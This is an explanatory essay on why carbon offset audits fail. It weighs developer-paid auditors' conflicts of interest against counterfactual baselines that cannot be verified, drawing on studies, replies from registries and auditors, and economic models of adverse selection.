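# Why carbon offset audits fail: auditor incentives or unverifiable baselines

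## How carbon credits are calculated and who checks them

A carbon credit, or carbon offset, is a tradable claim that a project has avoided, reduced or removed one tonne of carbon dioxide, or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. The buyer, usually a company or a government, counts the credit against a tonne of its own emissions. A firm that emits 10,000 tonnes in a year and buys 10,000 credits may call itself carbon neutral. If the projects saved less than the credits state, that claim is false, because some or all of the firm's emissions have not been offset.

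Governments have used credits to meet legal targets, mainly through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which the United Nations set up under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol so that rich countries could pay for emission cuts in poorer ones and count them as their own. A smaller scheme, Joint Implementation, did the same between countries that both had targets. Companies with climate pledges buy in the voluntary market, where private registries such as Verra and Gold Standard set the rules and issue the credits. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) count about 5.2 billion credits issued to date, 63% under the two UN schemes, in their research review *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* All these schemes require an auditor to check the developer's claim before credits are issued.

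### One project from design to sale

For example, a company might want to protect a tropical forest that farmers are clearing. The numbers below are illustrative, but real projects follow the same steps.

The company, known as the project developer, first picks a methodology, which is a registry's rulebook for calculating the credits of one type of project. It then writes a project description that sets out the project's boundary, its planned activities (such as paying for patrols and helping farmers get more from land they have already cleared), and how much forest would disappear without the project. In a step called validation, an auditor checks this design against the methodology before the registry accepts the project. Once the project is running, the developer measures and reports how much forest has been lost, and an auditor checks the report in a step called verification. The registry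 then reviews the file and issues the credits. Under Verra's *Registration and Issuance Process*, each credit gets a serial number, and the registry records when a buyer retires it, which means using it up so that nobody can sell it again.

The CDM's process was longer. According to Romm and colleagues, each project involved four reports, approval from the host country's government, a UN Executive Board, and two different auditing firms.

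The number of credits comes from a subtraction:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

The baseline is the emissions the developer assumes would have occurred without money from credits. Project emissions are the emissions that actually occurred under the project. Leakage is the emissions the project shifted elsewhere.

Suppose each hectare of cleared forest releases 400 tonnes of CO2. The developer's baseline is a loss of 1,000 hectares a year, or 400,000 tonnes. Satellite images show that farmers cleared 400 hectares in the project's first year, or 160,000 tonnes. The developer estimates that some farmers moved and cleared another 100 hectares outside the boundary, or 40,000 tonnes. That leaves 200,000 credits, before the registry holds some back as insurance against fire. Now keep the forest, the patrols and the satellite images exactly as they are and change only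 the baseline:

| Assumed loss without the project (hectares a year) | Baseline emissions (t) | Project emissions (t) | Leakage (t) | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 400,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,500 | 600,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 400,000 |

The same year of work earns nothing, 200,000 credits or 400,000, depending on the baseline. Because credits are the difference between larger numbers, a percentage error in the baseline becomes a larger percentage error in the credits. The multiplier is baseline emissions divided by credits. In the middle row it is two, so a baseline 10% too high yields 20% too many credits. The multiplier is ten for a project that claims to save only a tenth of its baseline emissions.

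In the forest projects that researchers have studied most, developers projected figures like the 1,000 hectares from past clearing in a reference area they chose themselves, according to Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. A reference area beside a new road will give a higher figure than one deep in the interior. Verra's newer method for these projects removes much of that choice, because Verra allocates the baseline from data on the whole jurisdiction. Some forest projects have been able to keep their baselines for ten years. *VCS Version 5* (2025), the current edition of Verra's rules, cuts this to five years for several project types, mostly from January 2027.

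A project has additionality if it would not have gone ahead without the revenue from credits. If the landowner never meant to let the farmers in, or if the government was about to send its own patrols, the forest would have fared the same without the developer, and the right number of credits is zero. Probst and colleagues treat additionality as a separate factor, *A*, which runs from 0 (the project would have happened anyway) to 1 (it depended wholly on the credits), and multiply the result of the subtraction by it. Separating the two makes most sense for a project like a wind farm. The developer may correctly measure the electricity generated and calculate the coal power it displaced, but if investors would have built the wind farm anyway, *A* and the saving are both zero.

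Leakage can be direct, as when the farmers in the example move next door. It can also happen through the market. A project that stops logging in one forest doesn't reduce demand for timber, so other companies log other forests. Romm and colleagues cite research estimating that market leakage from forest projects is typically above 70% of the saving. They also cite a study of 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru, in which 29 claimed no leakage and another 28 deducted a median of 6%. In the example, the saving before leakage is 240,000 tonnes, so leakage of 70% would leave 72,000 credits instead of 200,000.

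### What can be measured and what must be judged

Auditors can check a project's emissions against physical evidence, for example by comparing the developer's count of cleared hectares with other satellite images or by reading a wind farm's meter. The baseline describes what would have happened without the project, so nobody can observe it. Additionality depends on what investors or landowners would have decided, and market leakage depends on how a whole industry responds to a small cut in supply. Estimates of these can be good or bad, but they all require some judgment.

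Additionality is much harder to judge for some projects than for others. Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016), in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission, rate projects that destroy industrial waste gases as likely to be additional if no policy requires or promotes them. Destroying the gas brings in almost no money except from credits, so a plant's operator has little other reason to do it. A wind farm sells electricity, and credits add only a little to its income. Its developer can try to show additionality with an investment analysis, which compares the project's expected return without credits against a benchmark rate (8% for one group of Chinese wind projects). Slightly lower forecasts of wind speeds or power prices can push the return below the benchmark. Cames and colleagues call this test subjective and doubt that it works for large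 power projects, where ordinary variation in the other assumptions is much larger than the effect of the credits.

Developers also often fail to properly measure inputs that they could, such as carbon per hectare. Researchers can sample trees and soil, yet Probst and colleagues report a study of 12 forest projects whose developers used values 23% to 30% above those in the scientific literature. Every term in the forest example contains that number, so overstating it by 25% overstates the credits by 25%. Projects that hand out efficient cookstoves have a similar weakness, because most cookstove methodologies rely to some extent on simple surveys, and households may give the answer they think the developer wants. In one Indian trial, 40% of the households that received a new stove went on using the old one. A Gold Standard methodology that meters stove or fuel use directly has the lowest risk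 of over-crediting (issuing more credits than the tonnes actually saved) among the cookstove methodologies that the review covers.

A credit total may be wrong because of an unverifiable judgment or a factual error that a check could have caught, and the total alone doesn't show which.

### Who writes the rules and who pays whom

The registry approves the methodologies but has not always written them. Outside parties, including project developers, could draft a methodology and pay the registry to review it. Verra has now moved to a process it mainly leads itself. Gold Standard's *Fee Schedule* (2025) still exempts a methodology's developer from the certification fee on the first project to use it, which implies that the same party may write a methodology and then earn credits under it.

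The project developer hires and pays the auditor. In a reply to academic critics, Verra defends this arrangement by pointing out that the party seeking the certificate also typically pays for financial audits and food safety inspections. Verra says projects differ too much for a standard price, so the parties negotiate the fee. It describes the auditor's job as determining whether a project has credibly followed the rules. Auditors need accreditation from a member of the International Accreditation Forum. Verra's staff review each audit before it issues any credits, and they can refuse the credits or reduce the number.

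Verra earns most of its money from the same developers. Under the fee schedule that Verra (2026) issued in July, the forest developer would pay USD 1,500 to list the project, USD 3,750 for the registration review and USD 5,000 for each verification review, half of it an advance on later fees. The larger charge is a levy of USD 0.23 per tonne claimed. Leaving aside the credits held back as insurance, the levy would be USD 46,000 a year on the baseline of 1,000 hectares, USD 92,000 on the baseline of 1,500, and nothing on the baseline of 500. Other registries collect at a different point. ACR (2026), for example, charges nothing to issue a credit and USD 0.30 to activate it.

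Verra calculates its levy on the tonnes that the developer claims, so the total levy for that period stays the same even if reviewers halve the claim. Verra loses only the USD 0.02 that account holders would have paid each time they transferred or retired one of the disallowed credits. But its income still rises with the volume of claims that developers bring to it, and developers can take their projects to a rival registry. Romm and colleagues conclude that registries have little motive to adopt stricter methodologies.

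Under Verra's published charges, auditors also pay the registry USD 5,000 a year to work in one of its programmes and USD 10,000 to apply for reinstatement after a suspension. The buyer of the credits pays the seller and has no part in choosing the auditor.

### How often the credits are wrong

Probst and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to compare credits issued with tonnes saved. They pooled 14 studies covering 2,346 projects, each of which set the projects against a credible comparison: similar forests outside any scheme, households that did not get a stove, or the same chemical plant in periods when it could not earn credits. These projects, together with others of the same type under the same rules, had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. They estimate that 812 million of these credits probably represent no real reduction, and that under 16%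 do (their rounded totals give slightly more).

The share of claimed reductions that projects achieved varied widely by type. Projects destroying the refrigerant by-product HFC-23 achieved 68%, avoided deforestation 25%, destruction of the industrial gas SF6 16%, and cookstoves 11%. For wind power in China and changes in forest management in the United States, the studies found no statistically significant reductions, and the authors entered both as zero. This may understate the total, because an effect too small or too noisy to detect may still be above zero, and these two types account for a large part of the missing tonnes. The estimate also leaves out forests that later burn and tonnes that two parties both count, which could make it too high. Verra rejects the findings of one group of forest researchers whose work the synthesis uses, saying that its own technical review found serious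 flaws in their method. Even if the estimate is too low, the real share would have to be several times higher for the credits to be sound.

Eight years earlier, Cames and colleagues had reached a similar verdict on the CDM by examining the rules and economics of each project type and rating how likely its reductions were to be additional and not overstated. They gave 85% of projects a low likelihood, 13% a medium one and 2% a high one. Weighted by the credits that the projects could supply between 2013 and 2020, the shares were 73%, 20% and 7%. The 85% figure comes from rating whole project types, so it doesn't show that 85% of CDM credits were fake, as people sometimes claim. Wind and hydropower make up about nine tenths of the projects in the lowest class, so the result depends heavily on the judgment that those two technologies rarely needed the revenue from credits.

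The International Emissions Trading Association (IETA, 2017), an industry group, objected to the study. It wrote to Cames and colleagues that the CDM's benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings and that the scheme had steadily improved. The first claim is compatible with the study, in which Cames and colleagues credit the CDM with spreading technology and building institutions. The claim of steady improvement conflicts with their finding that some rules had improved while the mix of projects got worse. Projects with no income apart from credits fell from about two thirds of the portfolio in 2007 to less than a quarter of the potential supply for 2013–2020.

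Auditors had approved these projects. Both studies measure how badly the system performed, but neither can show which part failed. Probst and colleagues write that quality depends on the rules, the choices developers make within them, and how thoroughly auditors and registries check, but they do not say how much each is to blame. Some critics hold that auditors approve weak claims because the developers they check also choose and pay them. Others hold that an independent auditor would fail too, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. A third explanation is that the methodologies are at fault, because an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed the rules will approve an inflated baseline whenever the rules allow one.

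## The case that auditors paid by their clients are the cause

Those who blame the auditors' incentives start from the unusual fact that a carbon credit representing no real reduction serves both seller and buyer as well as a sound one. The seller wants money, and the buyer wants something to count against its own emissions. Lund (2010), in *Dysfunctional Delegation*, concluded that the Clean Development Mechanism therefore needed credible supervision but lacked it, because developers chose and paid the auditors who were supposed to supervise them.

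Lund, a political scientist, drew on the theory of delegation, in which a principal gives up some control over a task by handing it to an agent that knows more about it. The principal here was the CDM's Executive Board, and the agents were the auditors, mostly large certification firms. The Board got expertise without having to build it up itself. But it couldn't watch everything the firms did, so it risked what the theory calls slack, agents following their own interests instead of the principal's.

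In most such arrangements, lax checks harm outsiders who then complain, as diners do when a food inspector passes a dirty kitchen and they get sick. Lund (2013) points out in her doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Governance in Practice*, that the CDM had no such third party. The developer, buyer and auditor lost nothing when the Board registered a project that would have gone ahead anyway. Environmental groups had 30 days to comment on each proposal, but they seldom did, and they knew far less about the projects than the developers and auditors did.

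Companies that buy credits voluntarily have a bit more to lose, because customers and journalists may criticize them for buying worthless ones. Ostfeld (2025), in *Offsetting Accountability*, a paper for the US branch of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, reports that trade in voluntary credits fell from USD 1.9 billion in 2022 to USD 723 million in 2023, partly because of press reports about worthless credits. So some buyers do care once a failure becomes public. But their reaction comes years after the audit and lowers demand across the whole market, so it does little to reward strict auditors.

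### What a refusal costs the auditor

A developer needs a new verification each time it claims credits, and Ostfeld notes that the firm that validated a project may also verify it, so a developer is worth much more to an auditor than a single fee. Developers don't have to threaten to switch auditors. Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, said in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* that auditors know developers are unlikely to rehire a firm that turns down large numbers of credits.

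Some made-up numbers illustrate the incentive. Suppose an audit earns a firm USD 10,000 after costs, and a satisfied developer hires the firm for five more. If the firm rejects an inflated claim, it loses USD 50,000 in later work, plus whatever it loses from other developers who hear about it. If it approves the claim, it loses money only if the registry finds out and acts. If a suspension would cost the firm USD 1 million, approving the claim pays as long as the risk of suspension is below 5%.

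That risk was probably far lower for most of the market's history. Verra has had a carbon standard since 2005 but, according to Ostfeld, had never suspended an auditor until it acted against four firms over rice projects in China. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets a quality threshold for registries, recently convened a working group of auditors, developers, registries and outside experts. ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) records the group's view that auditors face uneven consequences for errors that lead to excess credits, and that this can weaken their incentive to be careful.

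The developer has far more at stake in an audit than the fee. If a forest project claims 200,000 credits a year and each sells for USD 5, an auditor who cut the claim by 80% would cost the developer USD 800,000. That gives the developer a good reason to hire a different auditor next time.

Giles said in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast that refusing credits at the 80% level would be "likely fatal" to an auditing firm. By Probst and colleagues' estimates, auditors would have to reject roughly that share of credits, and nearly nine in ten from cookstove projects. If every firm became that strict at once, developers would have nowhere else to go, but a firm that does it alone will lose its clients to more lenient competitors.

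Giles goes too far in also arguing that no registry can fix this by policing auditors harder, since no penalty can match the loss of every client. A suspension can also close a firm, so a registry that reliably caught inflated claims could make leniency riskier for auditors than strictness. But the registry would have to be both able and willing to recognise inflated claims, and Ostfeld reports that issuance fees brought Verra USD 23 million in 2023, nearly 80% of its revenue.

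The threat of losing clients also depends on how easily a developer can find another auditor. Lund described a buyer's market under the CDM, where competition had forced prices down. Several studies reported that auditors were spending less time on each project and using more unqualified staff. ICVCM now describes a shortage. It counted about 80 auditing firms across 14 crediting programmes, with only 11 firms approved under five or more, and reports that ten firms carried out about 99% of recent CDM verifications. A firm with more work than it can staff can risk losing a client. This weakens the argument from repeat business, although a developer needs only one other firm willing to approve its project. Low fees still seem to be a worry, because the working group wants registries to publish the number of auditor days they expect for an audit, partly to deter underpaying.

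Some auditing firms probably depend on carbon clients much more than others. The largest auditors include SGS, DNV and Bureau Veritas, multinationals with plenty of other business, and losing one forest developer would hardly threaten them. They also have a reputation to protect in those other markets. The managers of their carbon departments may still have revenue targets, but none of the critics offers data on that.

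Giles and her co-author Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, add a second cause, self-serving bias, which is the largely unconscious tendency to read ambiguous evidence in favour of one's own side. They don't think that auditors are mostly corrupt. Experimenters have found this bias even in people who only imagine that they have a client. A carbon audit leaves a lot of room for it. Giles told the environmental news site Mongabay, for *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), that she had counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit. An auditor can give the client the benefit of the doubt on most of them without ever making a decision that feels dishonest.

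### The 95 over-credited projects

In July 2025 Giles and Coglianese published an editorial in *Science*, *Auditors Can't Save Carbon Offsets*, together with a longer report, *Third-Party Auditing Cannot Guarantee Carbon Offset Credibility*. Most of the report reviews research on auditors in other industries. In one of those studies, according to Ostfeld, environmental auditors paid by the client reported pollution up to 70% lower than independent auditors did. Most of the argument has been about the report's count of auditors in the carbon market.

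For this count, the two authors took 95 Verra-registered forest protection, rice cultivation and cookstove projects that either a registry or peer-reviewed research had already identified as seriously over-credited. They found 305 audits of these projects, about three per project. Of the 33 auditing firms that Verra listed as active in December 2024, 21 had carried out at least one of these audits.

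The scandals are hard to blame on a few bad firms, because 21 firms were involved. If one or two careless auditors had approved nearly all of these projects, Verra could solve the problem by removing them. Four different auditors approved a single project, the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe. Giles says it received as much as 30 times the credits it deserved, and all four were still auditing when she said so.

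The count cannot show that payment by the client caused the failures. That would require comparing these audits with audits of similar projects by firms that someone other than the client had chosen and paid, and the sample contains no such firms. It also contains no sound projects, and a list of 95 sound projects might well involve 21 firms too, because most auditors would probably appear in any large set of projects. If Verra had assigned 305 audits at random among 33 firms, each would have received about nine on average, and almost every firm would have received at least one.

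Some of the 33 firms may never audit forests, rice or stoves, since many auditors are accredited for only some types of project. If so, the 21 are a larger share of the firms that could have been involved. However, a single audit is enough to put a firm on the list, and a firm that verified a project's fifth year may have checked the monitoring against a baseline that a different firm had approved long before.

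A project receives credits only after an auditor approves it, so it shows little that auditors signed off in every case of over-crediting, a point both authors make repeatedly. Nobody outside the business knows how many weak projects auditors have turned away, or how often they made a developer lower its claim before the report was final. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) recommends that registries publish failed verifications and repeat relationships between auditors and clients. Those records would allow a much better test than the 95 projects do, because researchers could see whether strict auditors lose clients.

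### The objections from Verra and the auditors

Verra replied five days after the editorial. By its initial count, only four auditors had carried out most of the validations where problems came to light, and these cases make up less than 4% of all projects validated under its standard. Verra also said the editorial had mixed up different kinds of failure. The cookstove projects in the sample involve alleged fraud by the developer's former chief executive, and Verra says Kariba involves a self-acknowledged bad actor.

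The figure of four auditors doesn't contradict the figure of 21, because Verra counted only validations, while Giles and Coglianese counted every firm that had taken part in any audit. Verra's choice makes some sense, as auditors approve the baseline at validation. But its figure lacks a comparison too, because Verra doesn't give the four firms' share of the whole market. Auditing is concentrated, and if the same firms also carry out most validations of good projects, their share of the bad ones is little evidence against them. Verra also doesn't say whether they are the four firms that it suspended over the rice projects.

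The 4% figure is a weaker point. It comes from the paper's list of 95 projects, which is 3.8% of the 2,485 registered with Verra. The list covered three categories and included only cases that somebody had already exposed. The 4% would be an error rate only if the other 96% were sound, and nobody has checked most of them.

Giles and Coglianese answered the point about fraud in a reply that REDD-Monitor reprinted in *Caveat emptor*. They wrote that it doesn't matter why the projects received too many credits. Crime, mistakes and unwarranted assumptions can all play a part, and whatever the cause, the credits "weren't deserved, but many auditors nevertheless signed off." This is a good answer to claims that auditors guarantee the quality of credits, such as Verra's claim that they ensure a project's climate impacts are real. But it doesn't show that the auditors failed because of who paid them,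 since a developer who forges data may fool an independent auditor as well.

Verra also objected that the sources behind the sample do not identify the auditors' performance as an issue. That is hard to reconcile with Verra's own quotation from one of the reviews the paper relies on, which found little evidence that tighter forest methodologies between 2011 and 2019 had led to "greater due diligence by auditors". Ostfeld quotes a stronger statement by researchers who examined four of Verra's older forest methodologies and wrote that the worst over-crediting came less from the written requirements than from poor implementation by developers and poor verification by auditors. This is some of the best evidence for blaming the auditors, because it separates what the rules said from how people applied them, but it doesn't show that auditors paid by someone else would have verified the projects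 better.

Verra compares client-paid carbon audits with financial audits and food inspections, and argues that oversight matters more than who pays. In 2024 it began scoring auditors on consistency, accuracy and adherence to its standards, and firms that do badly must take corrective action or risk suspension. Giles and Coglianese reply that a common arrangement can still be biased, and that carbon auditing has the conditions under which research has found the bias to be strongest. Verra denies that payment by the developer stops auditors from acting independently, so it does dispute their central claim, although they say it never does. But it offers no evidence that its auditors are unbiased.

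The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies (IAVVB), which represents the auditors, responded soon afterwards. Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) reported on 1 August that IAVVB had alleged "misrepresentation through selective sampling", as though the study had presented the 95 projects as normal. The researchers denied this, and they are right. Their report states that the sample is not meant to be representative, and they chose extreme cases on purpose to see how many auditors were behind them. IAVVB also maintains that auditors only check conformity with the registry's rules and that the registry is responsible for the credits. According to Giles and Coglianese, IAVVB concedes that auditors' work contains "subjective bias" and says the practical difficulties of removing it are unresolved.

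Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets* quotes a critic who objects that the market no longer relies on an auditor's yes or no, because rating agencies now grade credits on a scale of risk. Ratings may help a careful buyer avoid the worst credits, but the number of credits a registry issues still depends on the audit.

### What the critics would change

If the problem is that developers choose and pay their auditors, the obvious remedy is to have someone else do both. Lund proposed in 2010 that the CDM's Executive Board should select and pay them. The Board could then give more work to strict firms, so auditors would have an incentive to be strict rather than lenient. Transparency International U.S. wants registries to assign auditors independently, for example by random selection from a qualified pool, and to sanction those who repeatedly approve projects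 that turn out to be over-credited. Renoster, a carbon credit rating company, had proposed random selection in 2024, along with paying auditors from a global fund and giving them a bonus for catching excess claims.

Verra turned down Renoster's proposals. According to Mongabay, Verra thinks random assignment would be complicated and could double the cost of an audit if the auditor came from another region. Some participants in ICVCM's working group thought that other ways of paying auditors might make audits more efficient and improve perceptions of their impartiality, but the group recorded this only as an observation. It formally recommended clearer rules on prohibited relationships, fee arrangements and repeat engagements. Under those rules, developers would still hire their own auditors.

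Giles and Coglianese don't promise that changing who pays auditors would solve the problem. Giles said in the podcast that there is no easy fix, that auditors aren't the only thing wrong with offsets, and that she would rather not discuss solutions until the industry admits there is a problem. She and Coglianese also accept much of what their critics say about the evidence. In the passage that Accounting Today quotes, they write that "no quantitative measurement can demonstrate that a project is additional or permanent", so auditors must judge whether the developer's assumptions are credible. They think this makes the conflict of interest worse, because there is seldom a fact that would prove an auditor wrong for favoring the client. But it also means that their explanation isn't only about money, since an auditor with no client to please would still have to decide whether to believe the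 developer's claim that a forest might have been cut down.

In her 2013 thesis, Lund also explains why paying auditors differently would not be enough. The CDM's rules for determining additionality left so much room for interpretation that auditors would find them hard to apply strictly, "no matter how good the intentions are". Her second proposal was to replace those rules.

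## The case that no auditor could verify the baseline

Some critics think auditors would have approved bad credits even if Verra or the CDM's Executive Board had chosen and paid them. Romm and colleagues come close to this view in their review, concluding that many of the market's problems are "likely intractable" and go well beyond isolated cases.

The case contains three claims that people often treat as one. First, nobody can observe the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the project. Second, developers know things about their own plans that auditors don't. Third, developers choose whether to take part, so a scheme attracts those whose baselines are too generous. These claims differ a lot in strength, and in how much a better auditor could do about the problems they describe.

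### Nobody observes the counterfactual

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined the CDM in 2008. Romm and colleagues quote its conclusion that "it is impossible to know with certainty whether any given project is additional". No amount of auditing will remove that uncertainty.

But uncertainty doesn't explain why the credits are wrong in one direction. Suppose the right baseline for the illustrative forest project is a loss of 1,000 hectares a year. Auditors can't tell, so they approve 800 hectares for half of such projects and 1,200 for the other half. A project with the low baseline earns 120,000 credits and one with the high baseline earns 280,000. The average is the correct 200,000, so a buyer with an equal mix of the two would get what it paid for. Errors that fall evenly on both sides can't produce a shortfall like the one Probst and colleagues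 found.

An honest auditor's errors stop cancelling out when the auditor must approve or reject each project and most should be rejected. If 900 of 1,000 projects would go ahead without credits and 100 depend on them, an auditor who judges 90% of each group correctly will approve 90 projects from each. Half the approved projects would have gone ahead anyway, so their credits offset nothing.

Van Benthem and Kerr (2011) point out a similar problem in *Bigger is Better*, an economic model of forest credits. In the countries that matter most, most forest is in no danger of being cleared. A government that used its own rough estimates without adjusting them would therefore mistake more safe plots for threatened ones than the reverse, and its baselines would be too generous on average.

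### What the developer knows and the auditor doesn't

The result of an investment analysis can depend on a single assumption. Suppose a wind farm costs USD 100 million to build, sells 250,000 megawatt-hours a year for 20 years, and costs USD 2.5 million a year to run. The project counts as additional only if its return without credits falls below the 8% benchmark.

If the developer assumes a power price of USD 50 per megawatt-hour, the farm nets USD 10 million a year and returns about 7.8%. That is below the benchmark, so the farm apparently needs the credits. At USD 52 the return is about 8.4%, and investors would apparently have built it anyway. If each megawatt-hour replaces coal power that would have emitted 0.8 tonnes, the project gets 200,000 credits a year at the lower price and none at the higher one. Lowering the benchmark to 7.5% would also disqualify the project, even at USD 50.

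Nobody knows what power will sell for in year 15, so an auditor can't call either price wrong. The developer has a better idea of its own expectations. It may privately expect USD 55, and it may accept a 7% return because the wind farm would please a provincial government or give it a foothold in a new market. Romm and colleagues make this point about benefits such as better public relations, which a regulator can't fully know or weigh. They cite a study of Chinese manufacturers under the CDM that found this gap in financial information can defeat even rigorous screening.

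This part of the case is weaker than it looks because someone knows the missing facts. If the developer told its bank to expect USD 55, the loan file will show that figure. An auditor with powers like a tax inspector's to see board minutes and loan applications could catch many developers who tell the registry one thing and their lenders another. But an auditor who hopes for repeat business has little reason to ask for those papers, so some claims that seem unverifiable may just not have been checked.

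Even with full access to a developer's records, an auditor could not verify some baselines. A developer that counted on credits from the beginning may never have decided what it would do without them, in which case no document records the answer.

### Who joins when the baseline is right on average

Voluntary participation causes over-crediting even if the regulator's baselines are correct on average. Suppose ten landowners would emit 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 tonnes without the scheme. The regulator can't tell them apart, but it knows the average is 55, so it gives each a baseline of 55.

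The landowner who would have emitted 10 tonnes anyway can now claim 45 credits. The next four can claim 35, 25, 15 and 5. These five collect 125 credits for changing nothing. The other five would emit more than 55 tonnes, so they have nothing to claim. In a compulsory scheme they would have to buy 125 credits to cover their excess, which would cancel the windfall, but in a voluntary scheme they stay out.

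An auditor could check everything here and find no error, because the average, the measured emissions and the subtraction are all correct. Economists call the problem adverse selection, a term they also use for insurance, where the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy.

The landowners don't need private information for this to happen. If all ten sign up without knowing their own emissions, the lowest five still collect 125 credits, because the others owe nothing for exceeding the baseline.

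The obvious remedy, a stricter baseline, can also discourage real cuts. Suppose each landowner can cut 10 tonnes at USD 2 a tonne, and credits sell for USD 5. With a baseline of 55 tonnes, the landowner at 60 tonnes can get down to 50 and earn five credits. The credits are worth USD 25 and the cuts cost USD 20, so this landowner joins. The landowner at 70 could only get down to 60, which earns no credits, and so stays out.

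| Baseline for everyone (t) | Landowners who make cuts | Credits issued | Tonnes really cut | Cheap cuts forgone (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 6 | 180 | 60 | 40 |
| 35 | 4 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 15 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

At a baseline of 15, the credits finally match the cuts, but eight of the ten landowners have dropped out, so the scheme has lost most of the cheap reductions it was meant to find. If the regulator could give each landowner a correct baseline, all ten would join, cut 100 tonnes and receive 100 credits. Adverse selection depends on errors in individual baselines, so estimating each one more accurately would reduce it.

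### How bad it gets in the economists' models

In *The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading*, Millard-Ball (2012) studied a proposed scheme that would have credited whole countries, rather than single projects, for keeping transport emissions below a baseline. He first estimated how accurately a formula set by a regulator in 2002 could have predicted each developing country's transport emissions in 2007. Even with the actual figures for economic growth and oil prices added later, the median error was 15.5%. He then tried baselines from 70% to 130% of the predicted emissions. In the main version, each country knew its own true figure and cut emissions only if doing so was profitable.

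At a carbon price of USD 20 a tonne, less than a quarter of the credits were real even at the best baseline, and the share fell to as little as a tenth at more generous ones. Global emissions rose at every baseline tested, because the buyers of worthless credits emitted more. Under much more favourable assumptions, with predictions only one year ahead and a price of USD 50, there was a baseline at which every credit was real, but only Azerbaijan and Lebanon took part.

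Millard-Ball also tested whether a more skilful forecaster would have done better. He estimated more than 1.3 million alternative models for each prediction period and picked the one that proved most accurate. Even with hindsight, the median error at five years fell only to 12.6%, and the results hardly changed. This is good evidence that expertise alone wouldn't make such a scheme work. An honest auditor in 2002 could not have known which model to pick.

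More data wouldn't fully solve the baseline problem, because a government knows which railways and fuel taxes it was already planning and the regulator doesn't. The regulator could put fuel prices and rail services into its formula, but then a country that raised its fuel tax would get a lower baseline and earn no credits for the change.

In his main version, Millard-Ball unrealistically assumes that countries know their own future perfectly. When he relaxes this assumption, the share of real credits stays low, and more of the worthless credits go to countries that did nothing and were lucky, as with the landowners who sign up blind. He considers making countries buy credits when they exceed the baseline, which would remove the one-sided bet. But this would also punish a country that made real cuts and then grew faster than anyone expected, and he doubts that governments would accept it.

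The results are so poor mainly because the cuts were small compared with the prediction errors. His model gives the lowest baseline at which a participant will still make cuts:

lowest acceptable baseline = emissions without the scheme − cut + (cost of the cut ÷ credit price)

For the landowner at 60 tonnes, the lowest acceptable baseline is 60 − 10 + 20/5, or 54. Any baseline between 54 and 60 persuades this landowner to join without giving away free credits, so the regulator has a margin of six tonnes. If the same landowner could eliminate all 60 tonnes at USD 2 each, the lowest acceptable baseline would be 24 and the margin would be 36 tonnes. A rough estimate could easily fall within that range. So the same uncertainty can ruin a scheme that cuts emissions by a few percent but do little harm to one that nearly eliminates them.

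Van Benthem and Kerr get a more hopeful result for forests. In their model, a landowner clears a plot if clearing is profitable, and the regulator's estimate of that profit is as likely to be too high as too low. Some landowners who would never have cleared therefore seem likely to, and the scheme pays them for forest that was not at risk. Others seem unlikely to clear, so the scheme offers them nothing and they cut down the forest. Even though the baselines are right on average, 45% of the credits in the main simulation are worthless.

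That figure applies when landowners can enter one plot at a time. If an owner has to enter ten plots together or none, the worthless share falls to 27%, and with 100 plots it falls to 2%. Errors on individual plots largely cancel out over a large area, and the owner can't enter only the plots with favourable baselines. This supports setting baselines for whole regions or countries.

However, the model assumes that errors on different plots are independent. A new road or a jump in the price of beef can change the prospects of every plot in a region at once, and then adding more plots helps much less. The countries in Millard-Ball's study are far bigger than 100 plots of forest, but most of the credits were still worthless.

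Van Benthem and Kerr also looked at paying less than full value for each credit to allow for the bad ones. This saves the buyer money but doesn't improve the mix of good and bad credits, because a lower price drives away landowners who would have to give up income, while those who earn credits without changing anything stay. In their later journal article, *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs* (2013), they conclude that offset policies are "never first-best" but can still be better than nothing, especially on a large scale.

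Neither model is based on actual carbon projects. Van Benthem and Kerr chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and Millard-Ball used real emissions data for a scheme that never existed, in a sector that supplied less than 1% of the CDM's reductions. The models show that serious over-crediting doesn't require a dishonest auditor, but not how much of the over-crediting in forest or cookstove projects came about this way.

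### Uncertain or unverifiable

Courts and doctors also act on counterfactuals, so it seems odd to say that an auditor can't. A judge may have to decide whether a patient would have lived if the hospital had acted sooner, and a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing whether the patient would recover without it.

Medicine avoids the problem by using comparison groups. Researchers assign the drug at random, so that the people who take it are not simply those who expected to do well, and measure the average difference between the groups, which doctors then rely on. A carbon scheme could in principle issue credits based on the same kind of comparison, and researchers have since compared forest projects with similar forests outside them. But an auditor who reads a single developer's file before the project starts has no such comparison.

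Courts rule on counterfactuals in individual cases, which shows that counterfactuals can be judged. Courts accept a conclusion that is more likely than not, can order both sides to hand over documents, and hear from an opponent with a strong interest in exposing a weak claim. Carbon audits have no such opponent, so the comparison with courts doesn't vindicate audits as registries run them.

A baseline is uncertain if the best estimate could be wrong, and unverifiable if an auditor has no practical way to tell an honest estimate from an inflated one. Every baseline is uncertain, but some are easier to verify than others. In the forest example, an auditor might be able to rule out any baseline below 700 hectares or above 1,300. The correct number of credits would then lie between 80,000 and 320,000. If the developer still thought the project worth doing with only 80,000 credits, a registry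 could issue that number and be fairly confident that all of them were real.

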